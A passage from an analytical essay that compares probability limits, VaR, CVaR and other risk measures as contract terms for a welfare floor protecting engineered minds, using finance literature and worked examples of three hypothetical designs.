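If the parties allow 1,200 units instead of 1,000, A passes too. If they then tighten ε from one in a million to one in ten million, A still passes, while B and C fail by enormous margins. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that a slight increase in the confidence level can raise VaR dramatically. A builder therefore appears perfectly safe if the probability of its shared fault is just under ε and catastrophic if it is just over, even though an engineer might not be able to tell the two faults apart.

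### Depth and number

An any-mind limit depends only on the probability that at least one mind falls below the threshold, not on how many fall or how far. The builder of C could make the torment a million times worse than the threshold without affecting compliance. The VaR limit does depend on total suffering, but only on whether it exceeds s, so adding suffering to a future that already exceeds s leaves the probability unchanged.

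Financial traders know this pattern from "naked" options, which the seller issues without holding anything to cover them. When such an option pays out only after an extreme market move, the seller usually keeps the premium but occasionally loses a vast amount. Sarykalin and colleagues use this as an example of a risk that VaR cannot capture. Design C likewise succeeds for long periods but on rare occasions suffers a loss far out of proportion to everything before it.

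Jansen and colleagues (2000), in *Portfolio Selection with Limited Downside Risk*, suggest that when investors risk having too little to live on, it may be better to treat all returns below the survival threshold as equally risky than to measure finer differences between them. This is reasonable when the threshold marks death, because an investor who can't survive gains nothing from a slightly smaller loss. Suffering has no such lower limit. A mind just below t would lose a great deal by falling a thousand times further below it, and a suffering-focused party has especially strong reason to care about the difference.

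The parties can partly fix this by setting several limits. They might allow S to exceed a million units with a probability of at most one in a million, and a billion units with a probability of at most one in a billion. Designs A and B meet both limits, but C violates the second because it produces a trillion units with a probability of one in a million. Beyond the last limit, extra suffering again makes no difference to whether a design complies. The parties could also set several thresholds for individual minds, with a limit of one in a million for severe pain and one in a billion for torment. C would violate the torment limit if its minds below the threshold are in torment, but this approach still doesn't distinguish one tormented mind from a billion.

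If expected suffering is at most b, then by Markov's inequality the probability that suffering reaches any positive level x is at most b/x. The converse is false, because a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 can satisfy all of these limits and still have an infinite mean.

### The advantage of failing together

Suppose the parties set the any-mind limit at 1 per cent. Design A violates it. The builder then links the minds so that they all fall or all stay safe, and cuts back on maintenance until the probability that they all fall is 1 per cent. The design now meets the limit, even though each mind's risk is ten thousand times higher than before and the expected number of fallen minds has risen from a thousand to ten million.

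The opposite change can make a compliant design break the limit. The builder of B could divide the population into a thousand groups of a million minds, each running a separately developed version with its own independent one-in-a-million fault. Expected suffering stays at 1,000 units, and a single fault now reaches a million minds instead of a billion. But the probability that at least one group falls rises to about one in a thousand, which exceeds an any-mind limit of one in a million. Separation is a common defence against common-cause failure, but under this limit a growth-oriented party looking for the easiest way to comply has a reason to avoid it.

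Some people would accept that result. Design B has a 999,999-in-a-million chance that no mind ever falls below the threshold, while A has almost no chance of this. Someone who cares above all whether a world contains any unacceptable suffering has a reason to choose B. A party that also cares how many minds suffer needs another term in the contract, such as a cap on the number of minds a single fault can affect.

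### What a probability limit has in its favour

Per-mind and any-mind limits require the parties to agree on which states lie below the threshold t, but not on whether torment is three times or a thousand times worse than the threshold state. Changing the exponent γ raised design C's expected suffering from a million units to a billion, but it has no effect on the probability that a mind falls below t. This helps in negotiations between parties with different values, because people who can't agree on how much worse torment is than severe pain may still agree that both are unacceptable.

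A probability limit can also be used when average suffering is infinite. For a Pareto distribution with index a and a smallest value of one unit, the VaR, which is the level that suffering exceeds with probability ε, is ε^(−1/a). With ε at 1 per cent, this is about 22 units for an index of 1.5, 100 for an index of 1 and 10,000 for an index of one half. The last two distributions have infinite averages, but all three have a finite VaR. A finite VaR can still be large. With ε at one in a million, the last distribution's VaR is a trillion units.

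An objector also cannot block a design merely by describing a larger disaster. The earlier example, a state of 10³⁰ units with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, adds at most 10⁻²⁰ to the probability of a breach, which is negligible next to a limit of one in a million. An objector who raises a far-fetched catastrophe has to show that it is reasonably likely before it can affect the decision.

Estimates of VaR are also steadier than estimates that depend on the far tail, because VaR leaves out very large losses, which are hard to measure. Sarykalin and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the model of the tail is poor and as a danger when it encourages someone to take large uncontrolled risks. Both points apply to engineered minds, because nobody has a good model of their worst states and those states are the main reason for wanting a floor.

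Another advantage of a per-mind limit is that, unlike a cap on expected suffering, it lets a builder make a promise to a particular mind, such as "Your chance of falling below this level is at most one in a million." A mind could understand that promise and hold the builder to it, and the promise may carry moral weight for that reason.

### When free information makes a builder worse off

Free information should not harm a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example of a chance-constrained problem in which it does harm. The expected value of a partly informative sample was negative, and that of perfect information was even lower.

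Schmidt and colleagues explain the effect with three equally likely values for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Their example carries over to a builder who knows that a training method has a mild, moderate or severe fault, each with a probability of one third. The builder can buy one of three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Cost | Faults against which it protects every mind |
|---|---|---|
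| Basic | 1 | mild |
| Standard | 2 | mild and moderate |
| Full | 6 | all three |

Suppose the any-mind limit is 50 per cent, which is far too lax but keeps the arithmetic simple. Without further information, basic safeguards leave a two-thirds chance of a fall below the threshold and break the limit. Standard safeguards leave a one-third chance and meet it, so the builder pays 2 for them.

Now suppose a free test reveals the fault before the builder chooses, and the limit applies to the updated probability. The builder pays 1 if the fault is mild and 2 if it is moderate. If it is severe, standard safeguards would certainly fail, so the builder has to pay 6. The average cost is (1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3, so the test has made the builder worse off by 1.

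But the test makes the minds better off, because it reduces their chance of a disaster from one-third to zero. Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why information nevertheless looks harmful. The calculation includes the builder's costs but leaves out the benefit of preventing suffering. The set of permitted plans also changes with what the builder learns, so the builder can't just carry on with the old plan.

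*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds a related condition for a cautious decision-maker who considers a range of probability distributions and judges each option by its worst expected result. It shows that free information cannot hurt such a person if they may ignore it, but can if they must act on it. When a floor applies to updated probabilities, the builder is not free to ignore a test result.

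A probability limit gives builders a motive not to look for faults. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, a fault has a probability of 0.8 per cent, and repairing it would cost 100 million dollars. A builder who never looks complies without spending anything. Even a free audit would have a 0.8 per cent chance of finding the fault and forcing the builder to repair it, which is an expected cost of 800,000 dollars. A builder who skips the audit avoids that expected cost but leaves the population with a 0.8 per cent risk that the audit would have removed.

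### The dispute over Blau's example

Charnes and Cooper answered Blau in 1975 with *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, which presents the dilemma as one that Blau believes follows from his version of a "basic" chance-constrained model. Hogan, Morris and Thompson renewed the criticism in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, a method that includes the cost of corrective action taken once the uncertain outcome is known. They concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique", and found little evidence that people who applied it took the necessary care. In a 1983 response, Charnes and Cooper called the example behind this general criticism artificial and the analysis of it mistaken.

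The later literature mostly supports the critics on the central point. Schmidt and colleagues report that LaValle's rigorous 1986 analysis confirmed that information can have negative value under a chance constraint. Jagannathan had suggested replacing the limit with a trade-off between cost and the probability of a breach, which led to an exchange with LaValle. Nau then used one of Jagannathan's examples in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained model.

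This happens because chance constraints violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that mixing the same third gamble into two others should not reverse someone's preference between them. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent. A cheap design has a 0.9 per cent risk and an expensive one has a 0.1 per cent risk, so both comply and the builder prefers the cheap one. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the builder's choice goes ahead or is replaced by a contractor's design with a 1.5 per cent risk. The overall risk is 1.2 per cent with the cheap design and 0.8 per cent with the expensive one. Only the expensive design now complies, so the preference reverses. Schmidt and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Wakker that anyone who violates independence can be worse off with more information, provided they foresee their later choices correctly and ignore outcomes that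 can no longer happen.

### Ways to repair the limit

One repair is to apply the limit to the probability of a fall averaged over everything the builder might learn. The builder could then ignore the test and keep the old plan, so information can no longer do harm. But in the three-fault example, the cheapest permitted plan is to buy basic safeguards for a mild fault, standard ones for a moderate fault and only basic ones for a severe fault. The average probability of a fall is one third, which is within the limit, and the average cost drops to 4/3. When the test shows a severe fault, the builder knows that the minds will fall and lets it happen, because they would have been safe under the other test results. Schmidt and colleagues consider it questionable to recommend the equivalent climate policy, which is to give up on cutting emissions after learning that the climate is highly sensitive.

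They prefer to add a penalty proportional to the probability of a breach, and to minimise cost plus penalty. If the penalty is 9 when a breach is certain, the builder in the example chooses standard safeguards without the test, for a total of 2 + 9/3 = 5. With the test, the builder buys the safeguards that each fault requires and pays 3 on average, so the information is now worth 2. But if the penalty is only 4, a builder who finds a severe fault will buy basic safeguards for 1 and accept the breach, since 1 + 4 is less than 6. A penalty therefore makes information valuable but no longer guarantees a floor, and a party that thinks no benefit can outweigh torment can't set a finite one.

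A penalty on risk can still produce results close to those of a limit. University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) reports work by Avakumović and Blanz in which a fixed climate target and a risk penalty led to nearly equivalent outcomes after the researchers updated the climate component of their model. In a bargain over minds, the parties would first have to agree on the size of the penalty, and Schmidt and colleagues admit that decision-makers find such a penalty hard to specify.

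Alternatively, the contract can require particular audits and apply the limit to the probability after each one. The builder can then no longer choose to stay ignorant, and can allow for the extra cost before signing. But there may still be no way to comply after bad news. If full safeguards did not exist in the example, a builder who found a severe fault would break the limit whatever safeguards they bought. The timing of the audits therefore matters. Before the first mind runs, the builder can always comply by creating none, but they no longer have that option once a billion minds are running.

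## A limit on the average of the worst outcomes

A probability limit restricts how often a disaster may happen but not how large it may be. The parties can instead group the worst futures together, average the suffering in them and cap that average. They choose a confidence level β, and the worst 1 − β share of the probability becomes the tail. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average of S over the tail, and the builder may run only designs that satisfy

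CVaR_β(S) ≤ b.

For example, if β is 99 per cent and b is 100,000, average suffering in the worst 1 per cent of possible futures must not exceed 100,000 units.

VaR is the lower edge of the same tail. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe VaR as the smallest loss among a bank's worst cases and CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, as the average loss. They find it strange that banks mostly ask for the smallest. The two measures are related by

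CVaR_β(S) = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ VaR_u(S) du, with u running from β to 1.

With the futures ordered from least to most suffering, the integral adds up the suffering from position β to the end. This sum is Baumann's partial expectation, and dividing it by the width of the tail gives the average suffering in the tail.

### Outcomes at the edge of the tail

When an outcome has more probability than the tail has room for, the average must include only the part that fits. In design B, the disaster has a probability of one in a million and the safe future has the rest. At a confidence level of 99 per cent, the disaster fills only one ten-thousandth of the tail, and a small part of the safe future's probability fills the rest.

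The correct tail average is 100,000 units of suffering, but two shortcuts give wrong answers. Averaging over all futures at or above VaR gives the expected suffering of 1,000 units, because VaR is zero here and every future has at least zero suffering. Averaging only over futures strictly above VaR gives a billion units, because it includes only the disaster.

Acerbi and Tasche's definition includes a correction for this. Written for suffering instead of profit, and with v for VaR_β(S), it is

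CVaR_β(S) = 1/(1 − β) × { E[S; S ≥ v] − v × (P(S ≥ v) − (1 − β)) }.

E[S; S ≥ v] is the part of expected suffering that comes from futures where suffering is at least v. If the total probability of those futures is greater than the tail's probability, the second term subtracts v times the excess.

An example adapted from Sarykalin and colleagues shows how the correction works. Suppose six equally likely futures contain 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 and 60 units of suffering, and β is 7/12. The tail then has a probability of 5/12, which is equivalent to two and a half futures. It contains the futures with 60 and 20 units and half of the future with 10, so its average is (60 + 20 + 5)/2.5 = 34 units.

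The name "conditional value-at-risk" is slightly misleading, because CVaR is not always the average of S given that S has passed some level. If a contract defines the limit as "average suffering beyond VaR", that phrase could mean 1,000 units or a billion for the same design.

### The minimisation formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to compute CVaR without first finding VaR:

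CVaR_β(S) = min over c of { c + E[(S − c)⁺] / (1 − β) }.

Here c is a trial level of suffering, and (S − c)⁺ is the amount by which S exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. The formula takes c and adds the expected excess over c, multiplied by 1/(1 − β). When β is 99 per cent, each unit of expected excess adds 100 to the total.

Raising c by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(S > c)/(1 − β) from the second. This lowers the sum until the probability of exceeding c falls to 1 − β. The best c is therefore VaR, and the minimum is CVaR. For design B at 99 per cent, c = 0 gives 0 + 1,000/0.01 = 100,000. Raising c to 1,000 gives almost 101,000, so c = 0 is better.

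Under a contract that limits CVaR to b, a builder can prove compliance by producing one value of c for which the expression in the formula is at most b, because every value of c gives a number at least as high as CVaR. The parties don't have to agree on exactly where the tail begins.

It also helps a builder choose between combinations of safeguards. If S is a convex function of the builder's choices, so is CVaR, and a search cannot get stuck at a combination that is only better than its close neighbours. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that VaR can have many such local minima. Their 1999 proof assumes that losses vary continuously, which is untrue of designs B and C, but their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete distributions.

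### The three designs at 99 per cent

For design A, the number of fallen minds follows a bell curve almost exactly. Its mean is 1,000 and its standard deviation is the square root of 1,000, about 31.6. Rockafellar and Uryasev give a formula for the average of a bell curve's tail, which at 99 per cent lies about 2.665 standard deviations above the mean:

- Design A: 1,000 + 2.665 × 31.6 ≈ 1,084 units.
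- Design B: a one-in-a-million chance × 1 billion units ÷ 0.01 = 100,000 units.
- Design C: a one-in-a-million chance × 1 trillion units ÷ 0.01 = 100 million units.

A and B have the same expected suffering, but B's CVaR is about 92 times A's. CVaR also distinguishes B from C, although both pass every probability limit set at one in a million. With the CVaR limit b set at 100,000, A and B pass and C fails.

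For A, CVaR is close to VaR, which is about 1,074 units at the same level. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove a more general result for investors whose losses follow bell curves. If they must earn a given average return, and that requirement binds, minimising VaR, CVaR or the variance gives the same portfolio at confidence levels of at least 50 per cent. The choice between VaR and CVaR therefore matters mainly for designs with shared faults.

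### What the confidence level decides

Design B's CVaR is only 100,000 units, even though its disaster hits a billion minds, because the disaster takes up just one part in ten thousand of the worst 1 per cent of the probability. The other 9,999 parts contain no suffering and lower the average. A narrower tail includes fewer of these harmless futures. With β at 1 − 10⁻⁶, or 99.9999 per cent, the tail has the same probability as the disaster, so it contains only the disaster and CVaR is a billion.

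| Confidence level β | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 90% | 1,055 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 99% | 1,084 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 99.99% | 1,125 | 10 million | 10 billion |
| 99.9999% | 1,156 | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

(The figures for A use the bell curve, which makes the last two a few units too low.)

At a confidence level of zero, the tail covers every future and CVaR equals expected suffering. Above 99.9999 per cent, the figures for B and C stop rising because their tails contain only the disaster.

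Finance offers little guidance on which row to choose. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 90, 95 and 99 per cent as the levels in common use. But a bank that measures daily losses has about 250 trading days a year, so on average two or three of them fall in the worst 1 per cent. The parties to a welfare floor get only one future, so they can't offset a bad outcome with many ordinary ones.

Choosing β is a moral decision that no measurement of the minds could settle, because β fixes how much certain suffering the parties will treat as equal to a small chance of disaster. If a design causes x units of suffering in every future, its CVaR is x at every level. Under a 99 per cent limit, design B therefore counts the same as 100,000 minds certain to spend their lives at threshold depth. It counts the same as 1,000 such minds under a limit on expected suffering, and a billion under a 99.9999 per cent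 limit.

CVaR can also be calculated by letting a critic adjust the builder's probabilities. The critic may multiply the probability of any future by up to 1/(1 − β), lowering others so that the total stays at 1, and CVaR is the highest expected suffering the critic can reach. At 99 per cent the critic may multiply by 100, which raises the probability of the fault in design B from one in a million to one in ten thousand and gives 100,000 units. A party might therefore choose 99 per cent because it fears the builder has underestimated the probability of a shared fault a hundredfold, even if it has no special aversion to disasters.

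This protection doesn't extend to a mistake about design A. If each mind's chance of falling were one in ten thousand, A would have about 100,000 fallen minds, yet its calculated CVaR is 1,084 because the calculation treats the one-in-a-million figure as certain. The parties have to include their doubt about the rate in the distribution. Suppose they give a 1 per cent probability to the higher rate. Expected suffering only about doubles, to 1,990 units, but CVaR at 99 per cent rises to about 100,000 because the worst 1 per cent of futures are now those with the higher rate.

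### Rare disasters inside the tail

Inside the tail, CVaR is an ordinary average. Suppose a design has a fault with probability p, which causes L units of suffering, and no suffering otherwise. If p is no greater than 1 − β, then

CVaR_β(S) = p × L / (1 − β).

When all the suffering falls within the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, the 99 per cent tail average is 100 times expected suffering. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion units of suffering therefore counts the same as a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion, as it does under expected suffering.

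A suffering-focused party should therefore look closely at b when it replaces a limit on expected suffering with one on CVaR. Moving from E[S] ≤ 1,000 to a 99 per cent CVaR limit of 100,000 allows a design like A to have about 99,000 fallen minds on average instead of 1,000. It changes nothing for designs like B, as long as the fault's probability is at most 1 per cent. If b stays near 1,100 instead, A still passes, but B fails unless its builder makes the fault about 90 times rarer.

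The level also determines whether builders get credit for making faults independent. Suppose the builder of B again divides the minds into equal groups with independent faults, but now chooses the number of groups. Expected suffering is 1,000 units however many groups there are.

| Number of groups | Minds that one fault can reach | CVaR at 99% | CVaR at 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (design B) | 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 billion |
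| 1,000 | 1 million | 100,000 | about 1.5 million |
| 1 million | 1,000 | about 4,400 | about 9,100 |
| 1 billion (design A) | 1 | about 1,084 | about 1,156 |

Dividing the minds into a thousand groups broke the any-mind limit. It does not change CVaR at 99 per cent, because faults are still rare enough that all the suffering falls within the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. At 99.9999 per cent, it cuts CVaR by a factor of more than 600. To reward this kind of separation, the parties have to choose a tail narrower than the probability that at least one group fails.

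Even at a high confidence level, CVaR doesn't jump the way VaR does. With β at 99.9999 per cent, raising B's fault probability from 0.9 to 1.1 in a million moves VaR from zero to a billion units, but CVaR only from 900 million to a billion. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR also changes continuously with the confidence level, so changing the last decimal of β can't make a design that looked perfect look catastrophic.

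### The axioms of coherence

Banks used VaR widely before theorists agreed on what a measure of risk should do. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath with starting the axiomatic theory in 1999. A measure is coherent if it satisfies four axioms. For a measure ρ and two amounts of suffering S₁ and S₂, such as the totals from two developers, they are:

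- Monotonicity: if S₁ ≤ S₂ in every possible future, then ρ(S₁) ≤ ρ(S₂).
- Translation invariance: ρ(S + c) = ρ(S) + c for any fixed amount c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hS) = h × ρ(S) for any h above zero.
- Subadditivity: ρ(S₁ + S₂) ≤ ρ(S₁) + ρ(S₂).

In banking, translation invariance makes ρ an amount of money, because a bank that adds a million in cash reduces its risk by a million. Cash cannot cancel a fallen mind's suffering, so for a welfare floor the axiom means only that adding c units of certain suffering raises ρ by c. Positive homogeneity means that tripling the suffering in every future triples ρ. A party that wants deep suffering to count for more can still apply its exponent γ to each mind before adding up S.

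VaR satisfies every axiom except subadditivity. Suppose two independent projects each have a 4 per cent chance of a failure that causes 100 units of suffering, and the parties allow at most a 5 per cent chance of any suffering. Each project meets the limit by itself, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent, so the pair exceeds it. The table compares VaR with CVaR and with the faulty shortcut that averages over all futures at or above VaR.

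| Measure at 95% | One project | Sum of the separate figures | Both projects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average at or above VaR | 4 | 8 | 102 |
| CVaR | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

In the last row, the worst 5 per cent of futures for the combined projects consists of the 0.16 per cent in which both fail and 4.84 per cent in which one fails. The average is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2, well below 160. Acerbi and Tasche use a similar example, with two risky bonds that never default together, to show that VaR and the shortcut both fail the axiom. They prove that CVaR satisfies all four axioms whenever the expected loss is finite.

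Because CVaR is subadditive, a regulator can divide a CVaR limit among developers, as with a limit on expected suffering, however their faults are linked. In the talk *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath, one of the theory's founders, lists the inability to divide a limit this way within a firm among VaR's main defects. A CVaR limit can even be divided among single minds. In both A and B, each mind's own CVaR at 99 per cent is 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001 units, so the sum for a billion minds is 100,000 units. B's CVaR equals this upper bound because all its minds fall together, while A's is far below it because its minds fall separately.

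Acerbi and Tasche regard the axioms as the definition of risk. They refuse to call VaR a risk measure, and compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. Others doubt that subadditivity should be part of the definition.

Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues, in *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?*, point out that subadditivity can make a merger more dangerous when the risk measure determines how much capital a firm must hold. Suppose two independent firms each have a 6 per cent chance of losing 100 and hold capital equal to their CVaR at 95 per cent. That is 100 each, so each can always cover its loss. If they merge, their CVaR is only 107.2, and a merged firm that holds just this amount is 92.8 short if both parts lose 100, which has a probability of 0.36 per cent. Dhaene and colleagues propose adding a condition on behalf of the regulator, and find that VaR at a particular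 confidence level satisfies it at the lowest cost. A welfare floor faces this problem only if builders must keep a reserve, such as a fund for rescuing or compensating minds that fall below the floor, and CVaR sets its size.

*Bigger is not always safer* goes further and argues for rejecting subadditivity, because bank mergers can create new risks, including contagion between banks that lend to each other. Similarly, if two developers move all their minds onto one program, a fault that used to reach half the minds can now reach all of them. But subadditivity compares the risk of S₁ + S₂ with the separate risks of the same S₁ and S₂, and the merged program would produce a different total. The objection therefore supports recalculating CVaR after any merger instead of adding the old limits together, but it does not undermine the rule for dividing a limit among developers whose designs stay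 the same.

### Which limits guarantee others

Since suffering is never negative, a limit on one measure often guarantees a limit on another. Expected suffering and CVaR are linked in both directions:

E[S] ≤ CVaR_β(S) ≤ E[S] / (1 − β).

The average of the worst futures can't be lower than the average of all futures, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because the tail contributes (1 − β) × CVaR to expected suffering and the other futures contribute zero or more. Design B reaches the upper bound at 99 per cent, while A stays close to the lower one. Capping CVaR at b therefore also caps E[S] at b. If the parties limit E[S] instead, they have to set the limit at (1 − β) × b to guarantee a CVaR of at most b. At 99 per cent, that limit is one hundredth of b.

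CVaR also limits the probability of a disaster. VaR is the smallest amount of suffering in the tail, so it can't exceed the tail's average. If CVaR_β(S) ≤ b, then

P(S > b) ≤ 1 − β.

For larger disasters the guarantee is stronger. Take any level x above b and let p be the probability that S reaches it. Futures this bad all lie within the tail and contribute at least p × x/(1 − β) to its average, so

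P(S ≥ x) ≤ (1 − β) × b / x.

With b at 100,000 and β at 99 per cent, a future with a billion units can have a probability of at most one in a million, as in design B. If the parties instead apply the same b to expected suffering, Markov's inequality gives a bound of b/x, which is one in ten thousand here. The CVaR limit is therefore a hundred times stricter about large disasters.

The union bound gives P(K ≥ 1) ≤ E[K], where K is the number of fallen minds. If every fallen mind stays below the threshold for a whole lifetime, it adds at least one unit to S, so E[K] ≤ E[S]. A cap of one millionth of a unit on expected suffering then guarantees an any-mind limit of one in a million. An any-mind limit also guarantees the per-mind limit with the same ε, because whenever a particular mind falls, at least one mind has fallen. A cap of 1,000 units gives no useful limit, since every probability is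 below 1,000. The argument also fails if a mind can fall for just a day, because that counts towards K but adds almost nothing to S.

None of these guarantees holds in reverse with the same numbers. Design B meets a cap of 1,000 on expected suffering, but its CVaR at 99 per cent is 100,000. Design C has only a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 100,000 units, far below 1 per cent, but its CVaR is 100 million. Design A meets the per-mind limit but breaks the any-mind limit.

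### When the tail has no average

The first inequality, E[S] ≤ CVaR, means that CVaR is infinite whenever expected suffering is. The reverse is also true, because the futures below the tail can contribute only a finite amount. Replacing expected suffering with CVaR therefore does not avoid the problem of distributions with infinite averages.

For a Pareto distribution with an index a above 1,

CVaR_β(S) = VaR_β(S) × a / (a − 1).

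With a smallest value of one unit and β at 99 per cent, the figures are:

| Pareto index a | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 22 | about 65 |
| 1.1 | about 66 | about 720 |
| 1 | 100 | infinite |

As the index approaches 1, VaR rises slowly towards 100 while CVaR grows without limit. A party may choose CVaR because it includes the far tail, but this also makes the result depend on how thick that tail is. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR may perform worse than VaR on new data if the model of the tail is wrong. The ceilings that make expected suffering finite also make CVaR finite, and both values then depend on where the parties set the ceilings.

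### Other ways to measure the tail

CVaR gives every future in the tail the same weight per unit of probability and every other future none. Spectral measures allow the weight to rise gradually instead:

M(S) = ∫ φ(u) × VaR_u(S) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weights φ(u) are never negative, never fall as u rises and total 1. This lets the parties give some weight to ordinary futures, more to bad ones and the most to the worst. Every such measure is coherent. A simple version is mixed CVaR, a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest using it when the model of the tail may be wrong. With half the weight at 99 per cent and half at 99.9999 per cent, design B scores about 500 million units. Nearly all of that comes from the 99.9999 per cent level, so even a small weight on a very narrow tail can determine the result.

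The entropic measure uses an exponential function of total suffering:

(1/θ) × ln E[exp(θS)].

The parameter θ (theta) expresses aversion to risk. When all possible totals are much smaller than 1/θ, the entropic measure is close to their average, but totals much larger than 1/θ can bring it close to the worst case. With 1/θ at 100 million units, design A stays at about 1,000 and B rises to about 2.2 million. C reaches about 999 billion, because its one-in-a-million probability lowers the figure by only 1.4 billion from the full trillion. C has a thousand times B's suffering in every future but scores about 460,000 times as high, so the measure violates positive homogeneity and is not coherent. It is also infinite for any lognormal distribution, even though expected suffering and CVaR are finite, and Baumann favoured a lognormal model for future suffering.

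The far end of the range is the pure worst case, the greatest total that has any chance of occurring. Sarykalin and colleagues list both it and expected suffering as coherent measures. A and B tie at a billion units under this measure, because all the independent minds in A could fall by coincidence, although the probability is one in 10 to the power of six billion. A builder who makes a fault a thousand times rarer but still possible does not lower the worst case, so the only ways to comply are to create fewer minds or limit how much each can suffer.

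The table gives every measure for the three designs, in units of suffering except where it shows a probability.

| Measure | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Probability that a given mind falls | one in a million | one in a million | one in a million |
| Probability that any mind falls | all but certain | one in a million | one in a million |
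| VaR at 99% | about 1,074 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR at 99.9999% | about 1,150 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 99% | about 1,084 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| CVaR at 99.9999% | about 1,156 | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Mixed CVaR, half at each level | about 1,120 | about 500 million | about 500 billion |
| Entropic measure, 1/θ = 100 million | about 1,000 | about 2.2 million | about 999 billion |
| Worst case | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 trillion |

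## How a growth-oriented party would act under each limit

A growth-oriented party that has signed a welfare floor will look for the compliant design that gives it the most minds for its money. It has no reason to prevent more suffering than the limit requires, and it will leave in place the suffering that is most expensive to prevent.

Suppose the best available engineering gets each mind's chance of falling down to one in a million, and every fallen mind suffers one unit. The builder can make the faults independent, as in design A, or run every mind on one program with a shared fault, as in design B. Each limit then allows a different maximum population:

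| Limit | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Per-mind, one in a million | unlimited | unlimited |
| Any-mind, one in a million | 1 | unlimited |
| VaR, more than 1,000 units with probability at most one in a million | about 860 million | unlimited |
| Expected suffering, 1,000 units | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| CVaR at 99%, 100,000 units | about 99 billion | 1 billion |

Under an any-mind or VaR limit, a party that wants to grow would put every mind on the same program, because the limit then allows any number of extra minds. The CVaR limit instead allows a population 99 times larger if the minds are on separate programs than if they share one.

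### Two faults with different costs

Faults also differ in how much they cost to prevent. Suppose a design has two possible faults, which can't both occur. X has a probability of 1 per cent, causes 1,000 units of suffering and costs 1 to prevent. Y has a probability of 0.01 per cent, causes a billion units and costs 100 to prevent. The builder has four options:

| Faults prevented | Cost | Probability that any mind falls | E[S] | CVaR at 99% |
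|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1.01% | 100,010 | about 10 million |
| X | 1 | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Y | 100 | 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| both | 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under an any-mind limit of 0.01 per cent, the builder pays 1 to prevent X and leaves Y alone, so expected suffering stays at 100,000 units. Under a limit of 100 on expected suffering, or of 1,000 on CVaR at 99 per cent, the builder pays 100 to prevent Y and leaves X alone.

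No any-mind limit would make the builder prevent Y alone. With a limit from 0.01 per cent up to just below 1.01 per cent, the builder prevents only X. Below 0.01 per cent it must prevent both, and at 1.01 per cent or above it prevents neither. Per unit of money, preventing X removes ten thousand times as much probability as preventing Y, but only a hundredth as much expected suffering.

A builder may also be able to comply by splitting itself up, without preventing any suffering. Wang (2016) describes the method in lecture slides on banks that divide their business among subsidiaries to reduce the capital they must hold. If the limit applies to each firm's VaR at 99 per cent, a builder could set up 101 subsidiaries and make each responsible for the suffering in a different 1/101 of the possible futures. Each subsidiary has less than a 1 per cent chance of any suffering, so its VaR is zero,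 even if the group is certain to cause some. Splitting doesn't help under CVaR or expected suffering, because both are subadditive.

### An investor under a probability limit

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor responds to a limit of this kind. Their investor wants the highest expected utility from final wealth W and dislikes risk, so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Besides having a fixed budget, the investor must keep W at or above a floor F with probability at least 1 − α:

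maximise E[u(W)], subject to E[ξW] ≤ W₀ and P(W ≥ F) ≥ 1 − α.

W₀ is starting wealth. The state price ξ (xi) is what one dollar in a particular future costs today, divided by that future's probability. It is high in a crash, when money is scarce. Suppose a mild slump and a severe crash each have a 1 per cent probability, with state prices of 1 and 3. A promise of 100 dollars in the slump costs 1 dollar today, and the same promise in the crash costs 3 dollars. The two futures are equally likely, so an investor who only has to reduce the probability of a loss will insure against the slump, because that costs less.

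Basak and Shapiro's solution divides the possible futures into three regions by state price:

- In good futures, where ξ is low, wealth is above the floor and the investor behaves like someone without a limit.
- In intermediate futures, the investor buys just enough insurance to finish exactly at the floor.
- In the worst futures, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor buys no insurance and finishes below the floor.

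The boundary of the worst region depends only on α and the distribution of state prices, so investors leave the same futures uninsured regardless of their wealth or risk tolerance.

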